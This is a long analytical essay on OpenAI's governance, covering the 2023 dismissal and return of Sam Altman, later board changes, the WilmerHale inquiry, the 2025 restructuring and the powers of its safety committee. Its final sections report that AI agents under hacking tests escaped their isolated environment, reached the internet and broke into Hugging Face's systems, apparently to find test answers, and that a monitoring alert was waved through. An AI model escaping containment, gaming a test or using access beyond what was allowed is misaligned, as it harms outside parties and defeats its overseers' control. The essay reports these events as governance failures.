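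OpenAI also depended on the supercomputers Microsoft had built for it and on Microsoft's cloud services. Any new chief executive would have had to run OpenAI on the computers of a company that was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, so Microsoft didn't need to threaten to switch anything off. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology and could have carried on without OpenAI. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella told the jury that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear".

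The licence weakened the directors' last resort, which was to let OpenAI fail. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Toner may well have been right in principle, because a charity set up to make AI benefit humanity has no duty to survive in all circumstances. But the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed the letter for that reason. She expected Microsoft to care less about safety, so her signature is little evidence that she had confidence in Altman.

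The plan for a successor failed almost at once. The board told Murati about the dismissal on Thursday night, less than a day before announcing it. She had provided much of the evidence against Altman and, in 2022, had written down her criticisms of his management and apparently shared them with him. But she would not publicly defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours, from Sunday evening to Monday morning, about whether he could return.

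Murati's refusal mattered because she was the one person who could have told the staff that the complaints about Altman came from inside the company. Without her support, employees saw three outsiders and a chief scientist remove a popular leader for reasons the board would not explain. Shear, who replaced her, was new to OpenAI and had even less chance of winning over the staff.

The directors explained very little. An internal memo on Saturday attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out "malfeasance", according to headlines listed with The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. This made the dismissal seem like an overreaction to a misunderstanding. On Sunday the directors added that Altman's lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company properly, but gave no examples. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation. Altman also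 told the court that the board had given him little justification, Quartz (2026) reports.

Murati texted Altman that the directors had explained all their reasons to her. In her farewell message, quoted by Robison (2023), Toner wished the staff and the new board well without mentioning Altman. She gave her first detailed public account on a podcast in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. According to Fortune (2024), she accused him of withholding information from the board and sometimes lying to it outright.

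The directors may have kept quiet to protect their sources. Examples from the memo would have pointed to Murati and Sutskever, who both still worked at OpenAI. The directors may also have been worried about lawsuits, a possibility Altman raised in his messages to Murati. But by Monday both sources had signed the letter against the board, and the directors were still saying almost nothing while Altman's supporters shared their side widely.

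### The terms of Altman's return

Altman proposed the eventual deal on Tuesday. He would return as chief executive and Brockman would return to work, but neither would have a board seat. The new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Taylor would handle an inquiry into the dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had to leave the board, though Sutskever remained an employee until May 2024.

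The outgoing directors won some concessions, although the employees' letter had called for the whole board to resign. One director who had dismissed Altman kept his seat, neither Altman nor Brockman got theirs back, and outsiders would examine Altman's conduct. Altman complained to Microsoft's executives about the terms but accepted them to save the company. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers "too risky" because he was unpredictable and would have a say in Altman's future.

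However, those terms kept Altman off the board only until a new board decided otherwise, while the removed directors were gone permanently. The board's three directors were to appoint a larger board, on which Altman and Microsoft both wanted seats, according to Fortune (2023). With Toner and Sutskever gone, the board had nobody whose career was in AI safety or AI research.

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on its directors, but Altman asked Microsoft executives about candidates. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* names several people they discussed. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, strongly opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her too, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board.

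Nadella pointed out in court that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. But the board would have struggled to ignore a company that was offering to hire the entire staff. The independence tests described earlier would not detect this kind of influence. Desmond-Hellmann has none of the business ties that critics have found among her colleagues, and a suggestion from Nadella does not make her beholden to him. But Microsoft, an investor, had a chance to object to candidates before they were chosen, and it objected to those with links to its rivals.

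None of the directors Nadella suggested had a background in safety. When asked why, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Fortune (2025) reports that other investors later insisted to Altman that the nonprofit's board must never again be able to put their money at risk.

### Independent but overpowered?

The directors' defenders can argue that they did exactly what independent directors are meant to do. They decided that the chief executive was preventing them from supervising him, and they removed him despite his popularity and the money at stake. Directors need to trust the chief executive's word to do much of their job, and McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

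David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, supported this view in court. He testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, and that it shouldn't tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. But Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed their version of the facts was correct.

Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* reports that Shivon Zilis, one of the directors who had left earlier in 2023, also testified to concerns about Altman's candour. One concern was a proposed deal to buy power from Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. Both men disclosed their interest and did not vote, but Zilis still found the deal strange. Her evidence is more persuasive because she considered Altman a friend, though the fact that she has four children with Musk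 weakens it.

The outside directors were clearly willing to decide against the chief executive, and they resisted enormous pressure for four days. They had legal control throughout, but only over OpenAI, and its employees were free to leave. This part of the defence is convincing, but it does not explain why the directors had done so little to prepare for a reaction they might have foreseen.

### Too little evidence and preparation

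Sutskever's deposition is the best evidence for the criticism that the board acted carelessly. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. Much of his memo repeated what Murati had told him. He wrote, for example, that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

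He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain people, but didn't know whether they had. He also hadn't spoken to several of the witnesses he named, because it "didn't occur" to him. By 2025 he thought second-hand information should lead to further investigation.

That seriously weakens the memo, but it does less damage to the case against Altman. Murati later confirmed the main allegation under oath. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes her testimony that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She also described her concerns as entirely about management, which doesn't obviously support a dismissal on safety grounds. Toner and McCauley knew without the memo what Altman had failed to tell them about ChatGPT. The directors probably had enough evidence to lose confidence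 in him, but they had not checked it well enough to persuade anyone who trusted him.

The board's lack of preparation is harder to excuse. It named Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would support the decision. She called Microsoft only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Sutskever worked with the employees every day, yet he wrongly expected them not to "feel strongly either way". Nadella called the affair "amateur city". He had an interest in saying so, but the board had removed the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups without a workable plan for the next day.

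The need for secrecy partly explains why the board prepared so little. Every interview or call to an investor would have made it more likely that Altman found out and organised his supporters before the vote. The directors may have been right that they could dismiss him only by surprise, but they could still have asked Murati for a firm commitment on Thursday night and called off the announcement if she refused. They could also have written a detailed explanation in advance. It might not have won over employees with shares to sell, but it would have given Nadella and the public something to weigh against the claim of a coup.

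### Rivalry, Anthropic and personal motives

OpenAI's lawyers suggested in their questions to Sutskever that Toner had been too close to Anthropic. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI. Sutskever recalled it as praising Anthropic and thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea. This gave Toner a possible personal reason to want Altman gone. But she had been concerned about his openness since well before the paper, and Sutskever, who had supported removing her, voted with her to dismiss Altman a few weeks later.

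The lawyers also asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Holden Karnofsky, who had also been associated with it, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. This connection would be weak evidence of bias even if Toner and Karnofsky had been friends.

Sutskever testified that during the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the board talked with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would put them in charge of OpenAI. He remembered Toner as the most supportive director and did not remember any of the others opposing it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

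The timing counts against the idea that the directors removed Altman to hand his company to a competitor, which would have been a grave breach of their duties unless they honestly thought the mission required it. They had appointed Murati and announced a search for a permanent successor, and the merger talks with Anthropic came after senior people had begun to leave. By then the directors needed someone who could run an AI developer, and there weren't many candidates. Sutskever, who strongly opposed the merger, didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach.

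D'Angelo had a more ordinary conflict of interest, since Quora competed with OpenAI, but there is little sign that it influenced him. Altman's messages describe D'Angelo looking for a compromise over the weekend. Altman then proposed that D'Angelo stay on the board, which he probably would not have done if he believed D'Angelo was trying to sabotage the company.

It is easier to find a personal motive for Sutskever. In an email to colleagues that weekend, published in *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026), Scott wrote that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman. According to *Why Sam Altman was fired*, Scott described a fight over who got OpenAI's computing resources. Sutskever also complained in his memo that Altman had set Pachocki against him. This does not make his accusations false, but he was accusing his boss partly over disputes in which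 he was involved. The three outside directors had no such quarrel over computing or rank, but they could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever's vote.

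## Who stayed, who left and who joined OpenAI's board after 2023

Seventeen people have sat on OpenAI's board since the start of November 2023, and only Adam D'Angelo has served throughout. Sam Altman lost his board seat when he was fired and regained the seat sixteen weeks later. The other four directors from before the crisis never returned to the board.

The nonprofit's board governed the business directly until October 2025. In that month's restructuring, every member except Zico Kolter also became a director of OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business.

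| Director | Background | Arrival | Exit | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Before the crisis | Still serving | Both |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Before the crisis; returned March 8, 2024 | Dismissed November 17, 2023; serving again since his return | Both |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | Before the crisis | November 17, 2023, when the board dismissed Altman | Nonprofit |
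| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Before the crisis | November 2023, under the deal for Altman's return | Nonprofit |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher | Before the crisis | November 2023, under the same deal | Nonprofit |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Before the crisis | November 2023, under the same deal | Nonprofit |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; runs Sierra | November 2023, under the same deal | Still serving | Both |
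| Larry Summers | Former Treasury secretary | November 2023, under the same deal | Resigned November 19, 2025 | Both |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Elected March 8, 2024 | Still serving | Both |
| Nicole Seligman | Former top lawyer at Sony | Elected March 8, 2024 | Still serving | Both |
| Fidji Simo | Then chief executive of Instacart | Elected March 8, 2024 | Left by May 2025 for an executive job at OpenAI | Nonprofit |
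| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Appointed June 2024 | Still serving | Both |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Appointed August 2024 | Still serving | Foundation; observer at the Group |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Appointed January 2025 | Still serving | Both |
| David Vélez | Founder and head of Nubank | Appointed July 21, 2026 | Still serving | Both |
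| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | Appointed July 21, 2026 | Still serving | Both |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Appointed September 9, 2026 | Still serving | Foundation; observer at the Group |

On October 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's news page listed no board changes after Christiano's arrival, and there seem to have been none by early December.

### The director who stayed

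When Altman returned, D'Angelo was the only member of the new three-person board who had read Sutskever's memo and taken part in the decision to dismiss Altman. He could tell Taylor and Summers which complaints the old board had looked into and which rested on someone's word. He could also recognise if a problem recurred. If Altman had failed to tell the directors about a product launch in 2024, D'Angelo would have known that Toner and McCauley had made the same complaint about ChatGPT, whereas a new director might have assumed Altman was busy.

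However, D'Angelo had only one vote of three, and he had to supervise a chief executive he had just tried to remove. According to OpenAI, Taylor announced in March 2024 that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. D'Angelo therefore endorsed Altman less than four months after voting to dismiss him. He may have found the inquiry described below convincing, or decided that a second fight would destroy the company.

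D'Angelo is the only current outside director who was on the board during the crisis. If he left, the board would have to rely on documents and Altman's memory to know what had gone wrong.

### What the departures cost

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were known for worrying about the harm AI could do, as IMD's *The future is looking great for AI, less so for humanity* pointed out within days of the deal. After they left, the board had no AI safety specialist until Kolter joined in August 2024. In the meantime, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. A director with Toner's background would probably have asked harder questions about that decision than a former Treasury secretary could, though she might not have prevented it.

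The departures do not explain everything that changed at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, the former safety researcher who signed the employees' letter, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products during her years there, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. ChatGPT had come out a year before the crisis, and any board would have faced pressure to sell products.

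Later directors could reasonably conclude from the departures that they would lose their seats if they challenged Altman and failed. Three of the four people who voted to dismiss him lost theirs, while he was off the board for only sixteen weeks. Toner's case looks worst. Altman had tried to get her off the board over her paper on AI safety, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*, and she lost her seat weeks later.

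Keeping a board seat did not depend entirely on backing Altman. Brockman backed him and has not regained his seat. D'Angelo voted with Toner to remove Altman and kept his, apparently because he was willing to look for a compromise and both sides could accept him. Future dissenters might learn from this to negotiate earlier or prepare much better, and either would be an improvement on 2023. But they might also learn to keep quiet, which outsiders would find hard to notice.

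### Who chose the replacements

Altman had proposed Taylor and Summers as part of the deal for his return, and the outgoing directors accepted them. Those two and D'Angelo then elected Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo on the day they reinstated Altman as a director. Altman therefore had no vote on these three appointments, although he had discussed candidates with Microsoft's executives.

Chief executive Sam Altman has had a vote on every appointment since he rejoined the board, unless he recused himself. Six of the Foundation's eleven directors (Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano) joined after his return, so he had at least a formal chance to oppose most of the current board. His vote alone does not decide an appointment, and OpenAI has not published who suggested these directors or whether anyone objected to them.

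The new directors fixed one of the old board's weaknesses, its shortage of experienced directors. Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and the Importance of Corporate Governance*, find it impossible to justify the board's failure to recruit such people in the months before the crisis. Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo were already directors of large companies such as Pfizer, Paramount and Shopify when they joined.

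That experience would have helped in November 2023. A director who had been through a change of chief executive would probably have insisted on a successor who supported the decision. She might also have been slower to dismiss Altman, because experienced directors know how much damage a public fight does. Corporate experience is useful but not enough for a board that is meant to accept such damage sometimes for the sake of safety.

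### The WilmerHale inquiry

The deal for Altman's return included an inquiry into his dismissal. Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to supervise it, interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the inquiry. OpenAI announced the result on March 8, 2024.

WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, their advisers and OpenAI's executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It looked at the complaints that had reached the old board and at other issues that it came across itself. OpenAI then published a summary of a few paragraphs, which contains these findings:

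- The cause of the dismissal was a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman.
- The board's public statement of November 17 accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.
- The directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
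- They acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns.
- They had the authority to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Most of these findings are about the directors' conduct. Only the last one assesses Altman's, and it sets a very low standard. Little short of a serious crime, or something close to it, *mandates* a chief executive's removal. A board might have good reason to dismiss someone who often misleads it without being obliged to. The finding is therefore compatible with the view that Altman deserved dismissal and with the view that he did little wrong.

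In its public statement, the board wrote that Altman was not consistently candid with it. WilmerHale confirmed that this was the directors' real reason for removing him, but the summary does not address whether they were right, which a new director would most want to know.

The term "product safety" also needs careful reading. Directors had complained that Altman overstated how many changes to GPT-4 a safety committee had approved. The summary could correctly describe this as a matter of trust, because the complaint was about his honesty. But a board that can't trust what it is told about safety approvals has a safety problem, even if it has no specific concern about the product.

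OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. The summary gives no examples of what Altman told the directors or failed to tell them. It does not mention ChatGPT's launch, the OpenAI Startup Fund or how the lawyers weighed conflicting accounts. There were good reasons to keep some of this private, since many witnesses still worked for Altman, but OpenAI could have published a version without names. The public learned what Sutskever's memo contained only through Musk's lawsuit.

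The committee's members, Taylor and Summers, had not taken part in the dismissal, and Toner and McCauley had accepted both of them as directors. But Altman had proposed Taylor to handle the inquiry, and both men had joined the board under an agreement that made Altman chief executive again. Even honest directors with no financial tie to Altman would have felt pressure not to conclude that he should go, because they would then have had to dismiss him a second time, with the same employees ready to leave and the same offer from Microsoft.

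The special committee, not the law firm WilmerHale, expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman and recommended that the full board endorse their return. The summary contains no finding by the firm that Altman had been candid or that he should stay. Taylor and Summers may have had excellent reasons for their confidence, but the published findings alone do not justify it.

### New rules, a hotline and more committees

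The board announced several reforms along with the summary. It adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created new committees, including the Mission and Strategy Committee. Under the 2025 agreements, that committee's members must be available to meet the attorneys general twice a year, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

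The hotline should make it easier for employees to report a problem without first finding a sympathetic director. It would not have saved the old board, though, because the directors had already received complaints in 2023. They struggled because Murati and Sutskever would not defend the decision in front of the staff, and an anonymous caller can't do that either. A tip is useful mainly if the board investigates it and finds evidence it can show others.

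The conflict rules respond to a concern of the old directors. The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing press reports, wrote to Altman in May 2026 that those directors had known little about his personal investments and could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The new board created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, but did not disclose the details. James Comer, who chairs the House committee, asked for a briefing on the audit committee's work and for every conflict policy OpenAI had ever had.

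One episode in Comer's letter shows what the audit committee has to handle. Altman invested $375 million of his own money in the fusion company Helion in 2021. He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some employees reportedly stayed out of an internal discussion of the proposal because they feared their comments would end up in court.

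A good conflict policy allows a chief executive to make such a proposal but requires him to disclose his stake and leave the decision to people without one, who should get their own estimate of what the company is worth. Comer's letter describes no decision by the audit committee, so the episode does not show whether the new rules work. But the employees' nervousness suggests that at least some of them did not trust the rules to protect anyone who spoke up.

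None of these reforms changed the balance of power under which the old board lost. If the directors dismissed Altman again, they would have better procedures and probably better evidence, but they would still need the staff to stay.

### Microsoft takes a seat and gives it up

Soon after Altman's return, Microsoft was allowed to send a non-voting observer to the board's meetings. The board had only three members at first, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, so the observer could be one of four people at a full meeting. In his message to staff, Altman welcomed the arrangement and thanked Microsoft's executives for being ready to hire everyone if his return had failed.

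The main benefit of the observer seat for Microsoft was information. Microsoft had received almost no warning of Altman's dismissal, and an observer would normally hear about trouble much earlier. That might have made the board more careful, but it could also have made it harder to act against Altman. Directors would have had to exclude the observer to discuss his future, and the exclusion itself could have alerted Microsoft.

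Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, after about eight months. It said the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. Competition authorities were examining its relationship with OpenAI at the time, so it also had a legal reason to leave.

OpenAI's directors could then meet without a business partner present. This made them more independent, but only to a limited extent, because OpenAI still depended on Microsoft, whose executives could call Altman or Taylor whenever they liked.

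### Summers's resignation and the appointments of 2026

Summers resigned on November 19, 2025, three weeks after becoming a director of the new OpenAI Group. Emails had shown that he stayed in touch with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he said he was "deeply ashamed" and was withdrawing from public commitments. OpenAI said it respected his decision and thanked him for his contributions (Fortune, 2025).

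Nothing suggests that Summers's resignation had to do with a dispute at OpenAI. He and Taylor had supervised the WilmerHale inquiry, so Taylor is now the only director who can explain firsthand why the committee decided to trust Altman. During the crisis, Microsoft's president had called Summers too risky because he was unpredictable. A board that supervises a powerful chief executive could benefit from one or two unpredictable members.

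Nobody filled the gap for eight months. The OpenAI Foundation then announced the appointment of Vélez and Vince, whose banks are both OpenAI customers. Dina saw their appointment as the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to go public. Simo left her executive post the same month to recover from a chronic illness, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down To Focus On Recovery* (2026). She did not rejoin the board.

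Christiano's appointment in September brought back some of the safety expertise lost in 2023. Like Kolter, he became a director of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and a non-voting observer at the Group. OpenAI had promised in October 2025 that a second Foundation director would move to this position within a year. By appointing someone new, OpenAI could keep that promise without removing anyone from the Group's board.

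The Foundation's board has more expertise in AI safety than the old board did, but the Group's board does not seem to. Kolter and Christiano, the two directors with careers in the subject, can speak but not vote at the Group's meetings.

### Can an AI company govern itself?

In May 2024, six months after leaving the board, Toner and McCauley (2024) published *AI Firms Mustn’t Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI’s Board* in The Economist. Drawing on the crisis, they argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them. They thought OpenAI should have been the best case for self-governance, because its directors answered to a mission instead of shareholders. If its board could not withstand the pressure of profit, they reasoned, no other company's was likely to. Business Insider reported that they also stood by their decision to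 dismiss Altman and cited what senior leaders at OpenAI had told them.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's account. They said the old board had asked them to serve and that they had first commissioned an outside review. They cited its finding that safety concerns had not caused Altman's dismissal. They also said they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

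The evidence supports Taylor and Summers's account of why the board dismissed Altman. Murati later testified that her concerns about him were entirely about management, and Toner and McCauley themselves emphasised in court that they could not trust him. But this does little to answer the argument about self-governance, because a board that cannot get reliable information from its chief executive cannot supervise safety or anything else, whatever its reasons for dismissing him.

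The new directors' own experience of Altman is weaker evidence, because he was under investigation for the first half of that period and had good reason to be open with the people in charge of it. The sworn testimony about his earlier behaviour does not contradict what they saw in 2024, but it makes the old board's complaint more credible than the new directors' reply suggested.

Toner and McCauley's larger claim has held up better. Taylor was chair and Summers was on the board when OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control. The proposal also did not require a majority of independent directors. The directors may have sincerely believed that a rich charity without control would serve the mission better. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to intervene to preserve the control that the board had been ready to give up. They obtained 20 concessions before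 agreeing not to object to the restructuring.

Events in 2026 supported the same conclusion. AI agents escaped their restraints and broke into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). In August, OpenAI paused training after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and then asked California for more regulation, according to headlines on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page. The pause is some evidence that the company can restrain itself, at least after something has gone wrong. By asking for regulation, OpenAI came close to conceding Toner and McCauley's point, though companies can also want rules for commercial reasons.

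The attorneys general could intervene in 2025 largely because OpenAI was a charity, and charity law gave them powers they would not have had over an ordinary start-up. The nonprofit board did not protect the mission by itself, but its existence gave officials outside the company the legal right to protect it. Toner and McCauley were therefore wrong to the extent that they treated OpenAI's structure as a failed experiment.

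## What OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee can do

Before October 2025, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full control of the business. The restructuring that month left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with two main powers. The Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and its Safety and Security Committee can overrule the Group on safety and security.

When OpenAI created the safety committee in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to judge his own company's safety. Paul Nakasone joined in June. That September, OpenAI made the committee an independent body that could delay releases, and Altman left it, according to thevergetoday's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*.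 Zico Kolter became its chair.

### Safety decisions without regard to profit

Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Group's directors and the committee's members may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when they decide safety or security issues.

Suppose the safety staff ask for two more months of testing, and the delay would cost $1 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could decide that the testing isn't worth $1 billion. OpenAI Group's directors have to ignore the money, but the mission is broad enough that they could find other reasons to release the model early. A director could argue that it would help doctors, or that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead. A director who mainly wants the revenue might sincerely come to believe either argument.

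The rule also depends on what counts as a safety or security decision. Releasing a model that could help people make weapons clearly counts, but buying the computers to train a larger model might not. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation, and the coalition also wants to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from November 2025, host Rob Wiblin suggested that "there's almost no limit" to the conditions the committee's members could put on releases if they can define the terms themselves. The committee could have very little to decide if the Group's executives define them.

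His guest, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, expects the attorneys general to be able to sue if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Stockholders with at least 2% of the Group could also sue, because the rule is in its charter. But investors with that much stock have little reason to sue to slow a release, so enforcement will probably depend on the two states.

### What the committee can approve or halt

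The committee belongs to the Foundation, so the Group's board cannot abolish it. Paragraph 9 gives it oversight of safety practices in the development and deployment of models. The paragraph also requires a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public has not seen it.

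Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. The committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own tests and the group finds the safeguards good enough. The Foundation must notify California before it makes any material change to this authority.

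Kolter, whose only board seat is at the Foundation, observes the Group's meetings under paragraph 10 and receives anything its directors are told about safety. This prevents the executives from telling the Group's board about a danger without telling him. But if they tell neither him nor the board, paragraph 10 doesn't help him, and as an observer he lacks a director's legal right to inspect the Group's records.

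### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. Suppose one of them helps approve the Group's plan for a March model launch, and in February the Foundation's board has to consider whether the launch is safe. She is reviewing a plan she already supported. If she votes to delay it, she also has to face executives and investors at the Group's next meeting.

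Paragraph 8 makes serving on both boards easier, because a director has the same duty on each when the subject is safety. Her duties still differ on everything else, and she may have to decide whether a question is about safety. Paragraph 21 requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training can remind directors which duty applies, but they may still care about a launch they have spent months planning.

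A few shared directors would be useful because they would hear about the Group's plans early and could routinely question its executives. A separate nonprofit board might know much less, and the two boards could spend their time fighting. But sharing nine of eleven directors is hard to justify if the Foundation is supposed to supervise the Group.

In November 2025 the safety committee's members were Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, and all but Kolter were also directors of the Group. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, the three members who sit on the Group's board can outvote the other two.

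### Does Christiano's appointment satisfy both states?

California and Delaware both wanted a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, but they worded the requirement differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the Group's board within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI met this condition about seven weeks before the deadline, when Christiano joined Kolter as the second such director.

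Paragraph 14 of California's memorandum requires that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, when the parties signed, one of the eight directors who then sat on both boards should have left the Group's board, but none did. Christiano was not a director at the time, so on this reading his appointment doesn't meet the requirement.

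"Current" could instead refer to whoever is a director when the year ends, in which case Christiano qualifies. That reading makes the word redundant, since anyone who serves on the board is a current director. But the two states coordinated their reviews and presumably wanted the same result, and Delaware's wording has no such restriction. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano "met that requirement, but just barely". The stricter reading fits the wording better, but OpenAI would probably win an argument about the requirement's purpose.

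The choice made little difference to the overlap between the boards. If an existing director had moved and Christiano had not joined, eight of ten Foundation directors would have sat on both boards, compared with nine of eleven now. Christiano also brought technical knowledge that only Kolter had on the committee before. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem.

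Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his advisory role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This recusal protects the government's work from his tie to OpenAI, and he can still take part in the committee's decisions.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that people should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That standard is difficult to apply to his own committee, because it does most of its work in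 private.

### Two formal delays and a "grantmaking organization"

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. Nobody had pushed back, he said.

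Kolter, the person best placed to know, said this under oath, and his testimony shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But he did not identify the models, the reasons for the delays or their length, so they could have been anything from a week's wait for missing test results to a three-month hold on a finished product. The lack of pushback may mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

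Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave less encouraging testimony. He indicated, when asked, that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He described the Group as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

Not For Private Gain argued that there was a worrying gap between this description and OpenAI's earlier commitments. Taylor's courtroom answer is weak evidence of how the board behaves, because he was asked about research staff and nobody expects the Foundation to run its own laboratory. Still, he could easily have mentioned that the nonprofit's committee can stop a release, and he instead credited the Group with ensuring safety.

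### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an environment designed to isolate them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said its own customers' data was not affected.

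In 2023, the directors acted on their concerns but could not make their decision last. In 2026, there is no public sign that the directors knew about the danger in time to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the warning signs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the alert in June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What is publicly known about the committee |
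|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating and using the internet without permission | Nothing |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff on call decide the test can continue | Nothing |
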